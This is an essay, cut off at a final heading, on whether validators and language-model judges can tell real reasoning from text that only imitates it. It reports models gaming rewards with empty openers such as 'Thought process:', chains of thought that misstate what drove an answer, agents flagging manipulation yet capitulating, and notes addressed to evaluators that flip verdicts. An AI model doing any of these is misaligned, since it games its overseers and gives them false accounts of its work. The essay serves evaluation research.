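# Whether evaluators can distinguish genuine reasoning from text that imitates it

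## What separates reasoning from text that looks like reasoning?

Developers and users often ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to show the steps behind an answer or give reasons for a decision. They then have a program, another language model or a person grade the response. A good grade should mean that the model worked through the problem, but a model can also learn to write text that only looks like reasoning. Whether a grader can tell the difference depends partly on what "genuine reasoning" means, and people use the phrase in several ways.

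### How a model writes its reasoning, and who grades it

A language model contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. In the first stage of training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers feed the network enormous amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The finished network takes in a text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so an answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred runs.

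Reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, is the series of steps a model writes before or alongside its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay, traces the practice to 2022, when researchers found that models solved simple logic and maths problems better if told to think step by step. From 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers trained models to do this without being told.

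Writing out steps helps because one run of the network performs a fixed amount of computation, however hard the question. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, point out that a model can write down a partial result and continue from it on the next run, so harder questions can get more steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) likens the text to working memory and argues that on sufficiently hard tasks, some of the reasoning has to pass through it. Other relevant reasoning may still stay out of the text. A system's stated justification for a decision is even less certain to reflect the reasoning behind it, since the system may write the justification after the decision.

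Developers then refine the model by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or from an automatic test, such as whether a maths answer is right or a piece of code runs. The model can score well in ways the developers did not intend. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score without improving what the developers wanted it to measure.

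An evaluator is anything that scores an output, and four kinds matter for reasoning text. A structural validator is a program that checks form, such as whether the required fields are filled in and whether the text cites a source. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. A process reward model scores each step separately and is trained on examples of good and bad steps. The fourth kind is a human reader. All four sometimes accept bad outputs, and the share of bad outputs that an evaluator accepts is its false positive rate.

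### Validity, faithfulness and causal importance

Suppose a shop uses a model to approve or refuse refunds and give reasons. Under the shop's policy, customers get their money back if they ask within 30 days of delivery and the item is fit for resale. One parcel arrived on 3 March, and the customer asked for a refund on 20 March. The box is scuffed but the item inside is fine. The shop's records list the customer as a premium member, which makes no difference under the policy. The model writes: "Delivered 3 March, requested 20 March: 17 days, within the 30 allowed. The item is fit for resale. Approve."

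This text is valid, in the sense that its steps are true and support the conclusion. Nwadike and colleagues ask that each step be correct under the rules of its domain and consistent with the other steps and the conclusion. They want this checked mechanically wherever possible, such as by redoing the arithmetic, and treat grading against a rubric as weaker evidence. Anyone with a calendar, the policy and the parcel can check the refund text without knowing anything about the model.

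Reasoning text is faithful when its written steps reflect what actually produced the model's answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) frames this as agreement between what the model relies on and what its text presents as support. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask that an explanation identify the causally important factors and correctly describe how they fit together, but not that it list every internal operation. They give an example of a failure from earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model partly used something like a lookup table of approximate sums, but when asked for its method, it described adding digit by digit with a carry, as taught in school. That method is valid, but the description leaves out part of what the model did.

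Causal importance is how much the answer, or its probability, depends on a given piece of the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give it an exact form. Let *V*(*s*) be the probability that the model, continuing from the text so far *s*, ends at a particular answer, and let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be that probability once the step *a* has been added. The importance of the step is the difference:

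*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

The researchers estimate both terms by having the model finish the text many times from each point (50 times in their main experiments) and counting how often it reaches each outcome. If 60% of continuations sampled just before the day count approve the refund, and 95% of those sampled just after it do, the day count has an importance of 0.35. A step that the model would almost certainly have written anyway scores close to zero, even if changing it would flip the answer, because *V*(*s*) already averages over continuations that contain it. Resampling from a step therefore measures something different from editing it.

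The refund shows how the properties come apart.

| What the model writes | How it reached the decision | Valid | Faithful | Causally important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approval quoted above | It counts the days as it writes, judges the item, and decides from both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same approval | It does all this internally, settles on approval, then writes its grounds down | Yes | Yes | No |
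| The same approval | It approves every premium member and adds a policy reason | Yes | No | No |
| The same approval | It needs the written count to settle the deadline, but forgives the scuffed box because the customer is a premium member | Yes | No | Yes |
| "3 March to 20 March is 47 days, over the limit. Refuse." | It miscounts as it writes and decides from the miscount | No | Yes | Yes |

Reasoning text can be important without being faithful. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found this on a hard medical-diagnosis task in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. Among correct answers that the model could not reach without reasoning text, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, but the text almost never mentioned it. Errors in the text can also be harmless. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then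 continues with the correct value, 13. A refund model that wrote "47 days" and approved the refund anyway would be doing the same.

Some researchers treat causal importance as part of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues require, among other conditions, that the answer depend on the written steps, and Nwadike and colleagues test faithfulness by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. By either standard, the model that settles the refund internally and then writes down its true grounds fails. That seems to me too strict for some purposes, because an auditor who wants to know why the shop paid would learn the truth from that text. The distinction matters in practice because models often write steps on which their answers hardly depend, and that alone doesn't show that the steps misdescribe the grounds for the answer.

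### One text, several processes

Four of the five cases in the table have identical text, so an evaluator that receives only the text can grade them differently only by chance. Philosophers have debated a much stronger version of this problem since 1981, when Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* against the idea that intelligence depends only on how a system behaves.

In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Block argued against a refined version, which counts a system as intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which at least one party's contributions make sense. The list is finite, so a simple machine can store it. When the judge types a sentence,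 the machine finds the stored conversations that open with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply, it does the same with the conversations that match the whole exchange so far. The machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

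So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Block gives the example of a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His argument rules out one kind of process but leaves room for many others. On his view, a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, not merely its makers'. It also would not have to think as people do, and hypothetical Martians with quite different psychology could be intelligent too.

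The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner process. If he is right, a sufficiently thorough examination of behaviour could in principle expose every imitation. That would be of little help to someone grading a single refund text. Block needed an enormous table because his opponents defined intelligence by everything a system *could* say in reply to anything. A model needs only a stock sentence with two dates in it to produce one good refund text without considering the policy.

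### What "genuine" might require

In *Position: Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, Rachel Lawrence and Jacqueline Maasch (2025) set a demanding standard for which processes count as reasoning. They use "reasoning zombie" for a system that behaves like a reasoner on the surface but has no valid reasoning mechanism inside. The name adapts the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that acts as though conscious but is not. They think perfect reasoning zombies are purely theoretical, but that imperfect ones already exist and researchers can often tell them from reasoners.

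Their definition treats reasoning as a process of applying rules. At each moment *t* the reasoner has beliefs *B*, evidence *E* and a set of rules *R*, and it gets its next beliefs by applying one of the rules, *r*:

*B*(*t*+1) = *r*(*B*(*t*), *E*(*t*+1))

A transition is valid if and only if it comes from applying a rule in the set exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". The rules may concern probabilities, and a system may learn them from data. The definition doesn't restrict which rule the system chooses, so it could pick rules at random and still reason validly. True conclusions also require soundness, which means the premises must be true. These are properties of the process, so a text can be valid even though no valid process produced it, as with the refund approval.

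An obvious objection is that people would fail too. Sean Goedecke makes it in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, though about a different paper. Researchers at Arizona State University had trained a very small model to shift letters along the alphabet, found that it failed on combinations unlike those in its training data, and concluded that chains of thought can be a mirage. Goedecke answers that the "principled reasoner" with whom the paper compares its model "simply does not exist", since people also rely on templates, include irrelevant details and do badly outside their own fields.

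The objection has some force against Lawrence and Maasch, but less than it first seems. A clerk who miscounts the days has not applied the rule exactly, but we would ordinarily say the clerk reasoned and made a mistake. However, Lawrence and Maasch expressly make no claims about human reasoning, and they allow that a zombie is good enough for some jobs. They want exactness where mistakes have serious consequences or conditions are unfamiliar, and in those cases the fact that humans share a weakness does not excuse it in a machine. They also meet one of Goedecke's demands, that anyone who calls AI reasoning fake should ideally define real reasoning precisely.

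The deeper disagreement is over which part of the process is the reasoning. Goedecke calls shifting letters by a fixed recipe mere computation, because reasoning involves choosing among options and changing direction when one fails. Nwadike and colleagues similarly describe reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what has turned up so far. Lawrence and Maasch hold that intelligence and creativity may come into the choosing, but that exact execution makes the process valid. Read literally, their definition would, awkwardly, seem to include Block's machine, which applies one rule without fail (find the conversations that begin like this, pick one, type the next line). It would also seem to include the refund model that approves every premium member, which follows its rule exactly but writes down a different one. A valid process can therefore still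 come with an unfaithful account of it. The version of the paper for a July 2026 machine-learning conference has a new title, *Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process*, and the slides that Lawrence and Maasch (2026) titled *What is AI reasoning?* no longer mention zombies, but the core definition is the same.

Both sides of this dispute accept that the models get results. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University still suspects the models of "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the written steps act like words a person mumbles to jog their memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the model reasons as a human would, and that an earlier round of critical results came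 from a quirk of models now obsolete. Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* argues that individual failures cannot prove that an ability is absent. Success alone does not identify the process behind it either. Evaluators can still determine whether the day count is right, whether the decision depends on it, and whether premium membership sways the outcome, without settling the definition of reasoning.

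### When a check is hard to fake

Block's critics objected that his machine could not be built. Block himself calculated that if there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, the machine must store about 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that his argument needed the machine only to be logically possible, which was enough for his purpose. But the size of the table matters to evaluators, because they face only imitations that somebody can build, and a machine that substitutes memory for intelligence in this way needs more memory than anyone could build.

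A check is hard to fake when passing it without the reasoning takes about as much work (computation, stored examples, training or human effort) as doing the reasoning. If the shop's validator only requires a non-empty "reason" field, one stock sentence will pass every time. If it recomputes the number of days, the model has to produce the right number for dates it did not know in advance. Storing the answer for every pair of dates in a single year would take 133,225 entries, so it is easier to do the subtraction. Evaluators also have to ask which piece of reasoning a check makes hard to skip. Recomputing the days tests subtraction, but it can't show whether premium membership decided the case, because the model can do the subtraction and ignore the result.

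A test's length and apparent difficulty are poor guides to how hard it is to pass by imitation. An hour of open conversation is too much for a lookup table, but Block noted that most people in such a test would ramble or lose interest, and that a modest table plus some tricks might do as well as they do. He had in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program that picked out key words and turned them into questions. It was only about two hundred lines long, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

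How much work imitation takes also depends on what the model has already seen. Nwadike and colleagues contrast a model that has seen three school maths problems of one type with a model that has seen ten thousand. The first may still have to reason through the next problem, while the second may only need to apply a familiar pattern. Training against an evaluator has a similar effect, because once the model has found an imitation that passes, it can reuse it in every text it writes after training.

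## What can a check on structure establish?

Structural validators take the least compute of any evaluator, and they always give the same result for the same input. Developers often place one between a model and the system it acts on to block decisions that are missing a part.

### How the checks work

Most validators start from a schema, which lists the fields an output must contain and what may go in each. A field might have to hold a number, a list with at least two entries, or one word from a fixed set. The usual format is JSON, which stores data under labels. A developer can run the validator on finished output and send the model an error message when something is missing. Software can also enforce the schema as the model writes, by ruling out every next token that would break it. Other validators search for patterns, such as one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the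 answer. An evidence-completeness gate blocks a decision until its record has an entry for each required piece of evidence.

Suppose the shop that uses a model for refunds now requires a decision record. The parcel is the one with the scuffed box.

| Field | Rule | Written after weighing the case | Written from a template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | At least two entries | "Delivered 3 March, requested 20 March: 17 days." "Box scuffed, item unmarked." | "Delivery and request dates reviewed." "Item condition reviewed." |
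| Alternatives | At least one, with a reason for rejecting it | "Deduct the cost of a new box. Rejected: the policy covers only the item." | "Refuse the refund. Rejected: the evidence does not support it." |
| Confidence | A number from 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Decision | "Approve" or "refuse" | Approve | Approve |

Both records pass. A model could write the one on the right for every parcel without opening an order.

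Valid form is weak evidence of good content, even when the model is under no pressure. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that models which followed the schema more than 97% of the time still got 17–31% of the values wrong. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that take customers' orders. With an enforced schema, the small model Gemma-2-2B always produced valid output but got the order right 2% of the time. The best model got it right 81% of the time. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports that enforcing a schema made more outputs valid but turned some failures into wrong answers in the correct form, which are harder to notice.

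### Required fields can create false content

A required field can also lead a model to invent an answer. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, showed thirteen models a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but none of the replies' text, and asked how people were reacting. When answering in prose, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in one of 40 trials. When it had to fill in a form with a required "sentiment" field, it made one up in all 40. Adding "insufficient evidence" as a permitted value reduced this to zero. The same option helped much less with the nine open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), which still invented a reaction in 60–100% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the form at all, which is honest but looks like a crash to the software that uses the output.

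Minimum counts have a similar effect. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, asked eight open-weight models to list items from real documents, such as the requests in an email, when the documents held fewer items than the schema's minimum. Showing the models the minimum raised the share of overlong lists from 34.5% to 55.4%. One email contained a single request, but the model returned three items: the request, a sentence of background, and "Thanks, Alan". About half of the added entries would pass a check that their text appears in the source. Sending the validator's error message back to the model, a common remedy, increased padding in every run tested, from 10% to 69% for one model.

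If the shop required two rejected alternatives for each refund, the model would probably list two even when it had considered one or none. The completed field would then be evidence that the model followed the rule, but not that it had weighed the alternatives.

### A gate that passed everything

*Evaluation Theater*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested a completeness gate in a simulated security-operations pipeline, where it matters more whether a model had good reasons. In such a pipeline, software raises an alert about suspicious activity on a company's network, and a model gathers evidence and gives a verdict. Some designs have elaborate safeguards. For example, the one in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) keeps all evidence in a ledger, and its components can challenge a proposed verdict if evidence is missing or if evidence in the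 ledger contradicts it.

The simulation ran eight frontier models through the pipeline and examined the 193 trials in which a model changed its verdict. The change was legitimate in 144 of them. In the other 49, the model had given in to social engineering, the kind of manipulation a con artist uses on an employee. An "Evidence Addressal Completeness" gate, which scored how fully each output dealt with the evidence, gave both groups a perfect 1.0 and blocked none of them.

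Bayes' theorem gives the value of that pass. The probability that a change was legitimate, given that it passed, is

*P*(legitimate | pass) = *P*(pass | legitimate) × *P*(legitimate) / *P*(pass)

Before the gate, *P*(legitimate) is 144/193, or about 75%. Both groups always passed, so *P*(pass | legitimate) and *P*(pass) are both 1, and learning that a changed verdict passed the gate leaves the probability at 75%. Because all 49 capitulations passed but the sample is small, their true pass rate could be as low as about 94%, which would raise the probability only to 76%. The 75% depends on the mix of cases in the simulation. A company whose attackers try harder would start from a lower figure, and a pass would not raise it.

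A gate that never blocks anything could still be useful. Models may address every piece of evidence because the pipeline requires it, and some might otherwise skip the awkward items. That would justify keeping the requirement, but not treating a pass as a sign that the model judged well. Developers treat a pass that way when they use such gates as easier-to-measure substitutes for other properties.

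### Suspicion in the record

Some of the capitulating models flagged the trick as suspicious in their structured output but changed the verdict anyway. *Evaluation Theater* calls this pattern "recognize-but-capitulate". *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* describes a similar pattern in agents that can take actions, which write a refusal in line with policy but still propose the unsafe action.

In the refund example's terms, the suspicion was on the form but did not decide the case. A completeness gate counts the suspicion as one more addressed item, so a model that states a doubt and ignores it scores as well as one that resolves it. A stricter rule could help. If the form had a yes-or-no field for "this request may be manipulation", the validator could refuse any change of verdict while the answer was yes. But that works only as long as models answer truthfully even when a yes stops them from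 changing the verdict.

*Evaluation Theater* proposes a different remedy, a "Cognitive Compliance Index" built on signals in the content that the gate ignores. It reports an AUROC of 0.934, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.899 to 0.966. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score puts a randomly chosen legitimate revision and a randomly chosen capitulation in the right order, with ties counting as half. The 193 verdicts form 144 × 49 = 7,056 such pairs, and an index with this AUROC would order about 6,590 of them correctly. The gate gives every output the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5, equal to chance.

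An AUROC does not determine how many mistakes the index would make in use, because that also depends on where the security team sets the threshold. As a rough guide, if the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 90% of capitulations would also stop about 20% of legitimate revisions. About 96% of the changes that got through would be legitimate, up from 75% without the check, but delaying one legitimate revision in five could be harmful when the alerts are urgent.

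The index might become less accurate if developers used it as a training reward. Nobody had trained the eight models to score well on it, which could have rewarded them for hiding the signals it uses. If voiced suspicion is one of those signals, training might teach a model to stop giving in, or to give in without mentioning that anything looked wrong. The second may well be easier to learn, and it would leave the security team worse off than before, because a person reading the record would also lose the warning. Training against a fixed score generally carries this risk, but a score that relies on candid remarks seems especially vulnerable.

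The nearest evidence comes from emotion recognition. In *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognize emotions in video and rewarded the content of its reasoning. A program split the reasoning text into clauses and gave credit when a clause was close in meaning to a cue in a reference explanation, such as a furrowed brow. A model can earn that credit without seeing a frown, by guessing that there is one because the voice sounds angry. The researchers therefore added a second training term, which hides part of the picture or sound and pushes the model to change what it says about the hidden part. Compared with their baseline, accuracy rose from 59% to 76% on questions about hidden video and from 33% to 51% on questions about hidden audio. Even with this term, the model still got about half of the audio questions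 wrong. An index for security verdicts would probably need a similar additional check, such as a test of whether the verdict still changes when the supposed new evidence is removed.

### Rewards for the right format

Developers already train models with structural checks called format rewards, which add points during reinforcement learning when an output has the required structure. *SATQuest* (2025) includes the code for two of them. The first checks the four tags that open and close the reasoning and the answer, and gives a quarter of a point for each tag that appears exactly once. The second divides the length of the text that fits the tag pattern by the length of the whole output. An output with nothing between its tags gets the full score from both.

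Researchers have addressed this weakness in several ways. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) deducts 0.6 for an empty reasoning block and keeps the total format bonus at 0.75, below the 1.0 for a correct answer, so that a well-formatted wrong answer never beats a correct one on format alone. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) requires at least 100 characters of reasoning. These rules stop the emptiest outputs, but a single word is enough to avoid the deduction, and one or two stock sentences are enough to reach 100 characters.

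A format reward can even discourage reasoning. In *FrameThinker* (2025), a model learning to analyse long videos could request particular frames before answering, but it lost the format reward if a request was badly formed. It soon learned to collect the reward safely by guessing without any reasoning, and the researchers dropped the reward. *MEM1* (2025) found that an agent trained with a format reward learned faster but ended with a lower exact-match score, 0.466 against 0.709 without the reward. *InftyThink+* (2026) omits the reward because the next step of its process cannot run on malformed text, so a model that breaks the format fails the task anyway.

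Leaving out format checks also causes problems. When *Think Twice* (2025) removed them from training, the model began to skip the reasoning and give only the answer. Format rewards are therefore good at keeping a place for reasoning in the output, but what the model puts there depends on the rest of the training.

### Empty blocks and stock reasoning

Later training can leave the space for reasoning empty again. Companies often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on examples from their own field. These examples usually contain questions and answers but no reasoning text. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions and answers without reasoning text. They sorted the reasoning in each output into four classes: valid (complete and non-empty), empty (tags with nothing between them), missing, or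 truncated.

For two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, valid reasoning on chemistry fell to 0% while accuracy rose to 50–57%, so the answers alone would have suggested that the models were improving. A third, Llama-R1-8B, also fell to 0% when the training examples had no reasoning tags, but it still gave valid reasoning 71% of the time when they had an empty pair of tags. The damage also spread to school maths problems, where Qwen3-8B gave valid reasoning only 60% of the time. It scored 80% overall but 98% on the problems where it did reason. It may simply have stopped writing its reasoning out, though it may also have kept reasoning mainly on the easier problems.

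Fine-tuning makes the model's output more like the examples, so an example with an empty reasoning block teaches the model to write an empty block. Excluding the empty block from the training calculation, so that the model gets no credit for copying it, preserved much more of the reasoning in most of the models. Twist and colleagues add that a valid block is not evidence of correct or trustworthy reasoning, and that treating it as evidence could create false confidence.

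A block full of text can be as uninformative as an empty one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) uses the name "template collapse" for reasoning that no longer depends on the question, and detects it by comparing outputs across a batch. If *X* is the input and *Z* the reasoning text, their mutual information *I*(*X*; *Z*) measures how much the text reveals about which input produced it. The researchers estimate this by averaging

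matched − marginal

over the batch, where "matched" is how well a text fits its own input and "marginal" is how well it fits the batch as a whole. For pure boilerplate the two are about equal and the estimate is near zero. In a simpler version, a program guesses which of 64 inputs each text came from, and boilerplate leaves it at the chance rate of 1.56%. This would expose the shop's template, since "Item condition reviewed" fits every parcel. A template that copied in the dates would do much better, because the dates identify the parcel whether or not they affected the decision.

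### What structure is good for

The chemistry result also supports structural checks. Reasoning had disappeared while accuracy rose, and a program that counted empty blocks found the problem with very little computation. More sophisticated evaluators can miss omissions of this kind. *ContractEval* (2026) planted faults in records of agents at work and gave an LLM judge, GPT-5.4, each record and the structure of steps the agent should have followed. The judge marked 157 of 200 omissions and 185 of 200 swaps as clean. A program that compares the recorded steps with the expected ones is designed to catch these faults, provided someone has specified the expected steps correctly.

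Fixed fields also make records comparable. *ExtractBench* (2026) distinguishes fields that have a value, fields that the model explicitly left blank, and fields that are absent. An evaluator who knows the right answer can then tell whether a model overlooked something or made something up. If the shop's records include a field that allows "none considered", the shop can count in seconds how often its model considered no alternative to a refund, which would be hard to do from free prose. The option also removes some of the pressure on the model to invent one.

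Structure can cover the order of the reasoning too. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining*, have a language model label each step of a maths solution as one of 20 activities, such as "Formulate Strategy" or "Apply Theorem". A program lines up the result with the steps of a stronger "teacher" model and charges one point for every step that appears on only one side. If δ is the cost of the best alignment and δ_worst the cost when nothing matches, then

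fitness = 1 − δ / δ_worst

Suppose teacher and student both take five steps, but the student swaps two neighbouring ones. The best alignment leaves one step unmatched on each side, so δ is 2. Since δ_worst is 10, the fitness is 0.8. A second measure, precision, falls when the student's process allows steps that the teacher did not take. The reward combines the two measures as 2 × fitness × precision / (fitness + precision).

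With one reinforcement-learning method, adding this reward raised the average score on five maths tests from 17.2 to 30.7, although more than half of the gain came from a single Korean university entrance exam. With two other methods the gains were small, and with a fourth the average fell. Replacing the teacher with weaker ones, whose accuracy dropped from 94% to 68%, made little difference to the student. Lee and colleagues conclude that the pattern of steps is informative even when the teacher's answer is wrong. This helps anyone without a strong teacher, but it also means that the reward cannot distinguish a correct solution from a wrong one with the same outline. When the researchers rewarded fitness without precision, which was included to limit padding, the model wrote longer chains with more kinds of step.

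Perhaps the strongest argument for structure is that it gives later checks something to examine. An evaluator can compare an evidence field with a log of what the agent actually opened, as *GroundEval* (2026) does. But the record has to contain the relevant facts. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), gates checked the evidence before an agent changed an airline's or retailer's database, but they did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. The gates rejected valid requests because they worked from a digest that omitted details such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity.

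Chang and Chang (2026) design a complete record for this purpose in *TRACE*. Its fields cover the claim, its type, the premises and evidence behind it, what is missing, which checks failed and how the record has changed. If a record breaks the schema, a storage service rejects it and reports which rule it broke. The service never overwrites a record, so corrections are stored as new versions. The system may not make a lasting change without a record, and it must hold back if the record is unreadable or the decisive evidence is unavailable.

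Their illustration is a flood rescue with invented numbers. A prediction service gives a boat trip through the North Channel a 0.92 chance of success, but the forecast also has a support score of only 0.28 and a warning score of 0.82 for conditions unfamiliar to the predictor. The gate holds the boat back, and the record lists a current view of the channel as the evidence that would settle the question. A drone then finds debris there, a new version of the record marks the route as rejected, and the boat takes a longer one. The support score here comes with the forecast. If the model arguing for the trip could write the score itself, the score would be no better evidence than the 0.9 in the shop's confidence field.

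Chang and Chang accept that limit. Their gates check whether fields are consistent, and a writer that fabricates evidence can pass every one. They rely on recording where each entry came from, and on tests that remove decisive evidence to see whether the verdict changes. TRACE is so far a specification without performance results, but Chang and Chang say in advance that they would call the gates "decorative" if removing them made no difference to how often the system accepts fluent but unsupported claims. The completeness gate in *Evaluation Theater* would have failed that test, since removing it would not have changed the outcome of any of the 193 trials.

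## Are language-model judges swayed by the look of reasoning?

An LLM judge reads the words that a structural validator ignores. Given the shop's template, it could notice that "Item condition reviewed" leaves out what the condition was. It can also evaluate free text that has no schema. But if careful-looking steps usually accompanied correct answers in its training text, the judge may accept an answer because of how the steps look.

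### What a judge sees and returns

The judge's prompt contains grading instructions, the question and the response. Often it also contains a reference answer, which the developer takes to be correct. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write such a judge as a function of the question *q*, the reference *r* and the response *o*:

*J*(*q*, *r*, *o*) → {YES, NO}

When a judge supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, a YES verdict gives a reward of 1 and a NO gives 0. Other judges pick the better of two responses or give a score, and some add a sentence or two explaining their choice or score.

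In the refund case, a judge given the reference answer "Approve" only has to compare one word. Without a reference, the judge has to count the days and apply the policy itself. Either way, the judge, like any evaluator that receives only the text, can't observe how the model reached its decision.

Weak judges are much more accurate when they have a reference answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested "decision models", which return a probability in one run without writing any text. Its tasks included JudgeBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses and guessing scores 50%. The least accurate decision model, Kev-4B, scored 66.6% on its own and 88.0% with a reference answer written by GPT-5.6. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before giving a verdict, scored 94.7% without a reference, so the best current judges are good at telling which answer is right.

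*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked for solutions to science problems that reach the right answer but skip the analysis the problem was meant to test, for example by homing in on a number through repeated halving. On the same 300 solutions, a Gemini judge flagged 26.4%, a Claude judge 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%, so the verdict depended heavily on which company's model was judging. Judges also missed shortcuts on problems they could not have solved themselves. Checking for faulty steps was a poor way to find shortcuts, because only about 42% of the solutions that a step checker flagged were shortcuts, and a search by halving contains no faulty steps if it is done correctly.

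### Openers that pass as answers

Zhao and colleagues discovered a much cruder problem when a training run collapsed. They were training a model by reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge and a reference answer for every question. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while the KL divergence, a measure of how far its output had drifted from the starting model's, rose sharply. The model had stopped answering the questions and wrote only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that 94.26% of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

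The researchers then tried ten empty responses on five sets of questions. The responses were a blank space, three punctuation marks, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. None contains an answer, so every YES from a judge is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for any opener and question set |
|---|---|---|
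| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (built for grading) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Some judges did much worse on particular kinds of question than their averages suggest. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted under 1% of the empty responses on a mixed set of factual questions but 28% on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. OpenAI's o1 accepted 0.4% on AIME but 17.6% on grade-school arithmetic. A developer who tested either judge on only one kind of question could have missed its weakness.

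Larger judges are not necessarily harder to fool, since Qwen2.5-72B was fooled about five times as often as the 7B version. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt cut the rate at which the 72B model was fooled on grade-school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero, which may hint at the reason. Perhaps a capable judge solves the problem, matches its own answer to the reference, and returns YES without really using the response. This is only a guess, and it fits less well with Llama 3 8B, a small model that was fooled 77% of the time. Removing the question also had much less effect on open-ended questions, where the rate fell from 62% to 50%.

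To fix this, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded answers published by other researchers. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually just states what the problem asks for. They labelled these fragments NO and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined data. The model's average false positive rate fell to 0.1%, although none of the ten test openers was in the added examples. It still agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

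Most of that improvement came from fine-tuning the same base model on the 160,000 graded answers, which alone cut the rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the truncated answers removed most of the remainder and lowered the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. Ordinary grading practice seems to teach a model most of what it needs to reject an empty answer.

A validator that requires a final answer would also reject a bare colon, but it would not catch extra text attached to a complete, wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack that searches for tokens that sway a particular judge. When the attackers appended realistic tokens to responses, false positive rates reached 27.5–58% on judges built from Llama models and at most 23% on those built from Qwen and Gemma.

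All the judges in the table are now old, and Gupta and Joshi's survey, from October 2026, still relies on the 2025 rates for the openers. In the closest test on newer judges, Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator to the wrong response. The note reversed 0.4% of the correct verdicts given by Opus 5.5 and 1.1% of those given by GPT-5.6 with reasoning. It reversed 77.3% for the small generative model Qwen3.5-4B and 0% to 49% for the decision models. These figures cannot replace the older ones, because a note to the evaluator is an instruction rather than an imitation of reasoning. They suggest that the best judges have become hard to fool with crude additions, and that the spread between models is as wide as before.

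Newer models are not always more reliable judges. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) had models referee a tabletop role-playing game in which players tried to talk them out of compulsory dice rolls. On average, the models let players skip about 9% of the rolls. Across the whole test, GPT-5.4 failed 18.2% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the older GPT-5 and 7.2% for the newer GPT-5.5.

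### Signs of thought around a real answer

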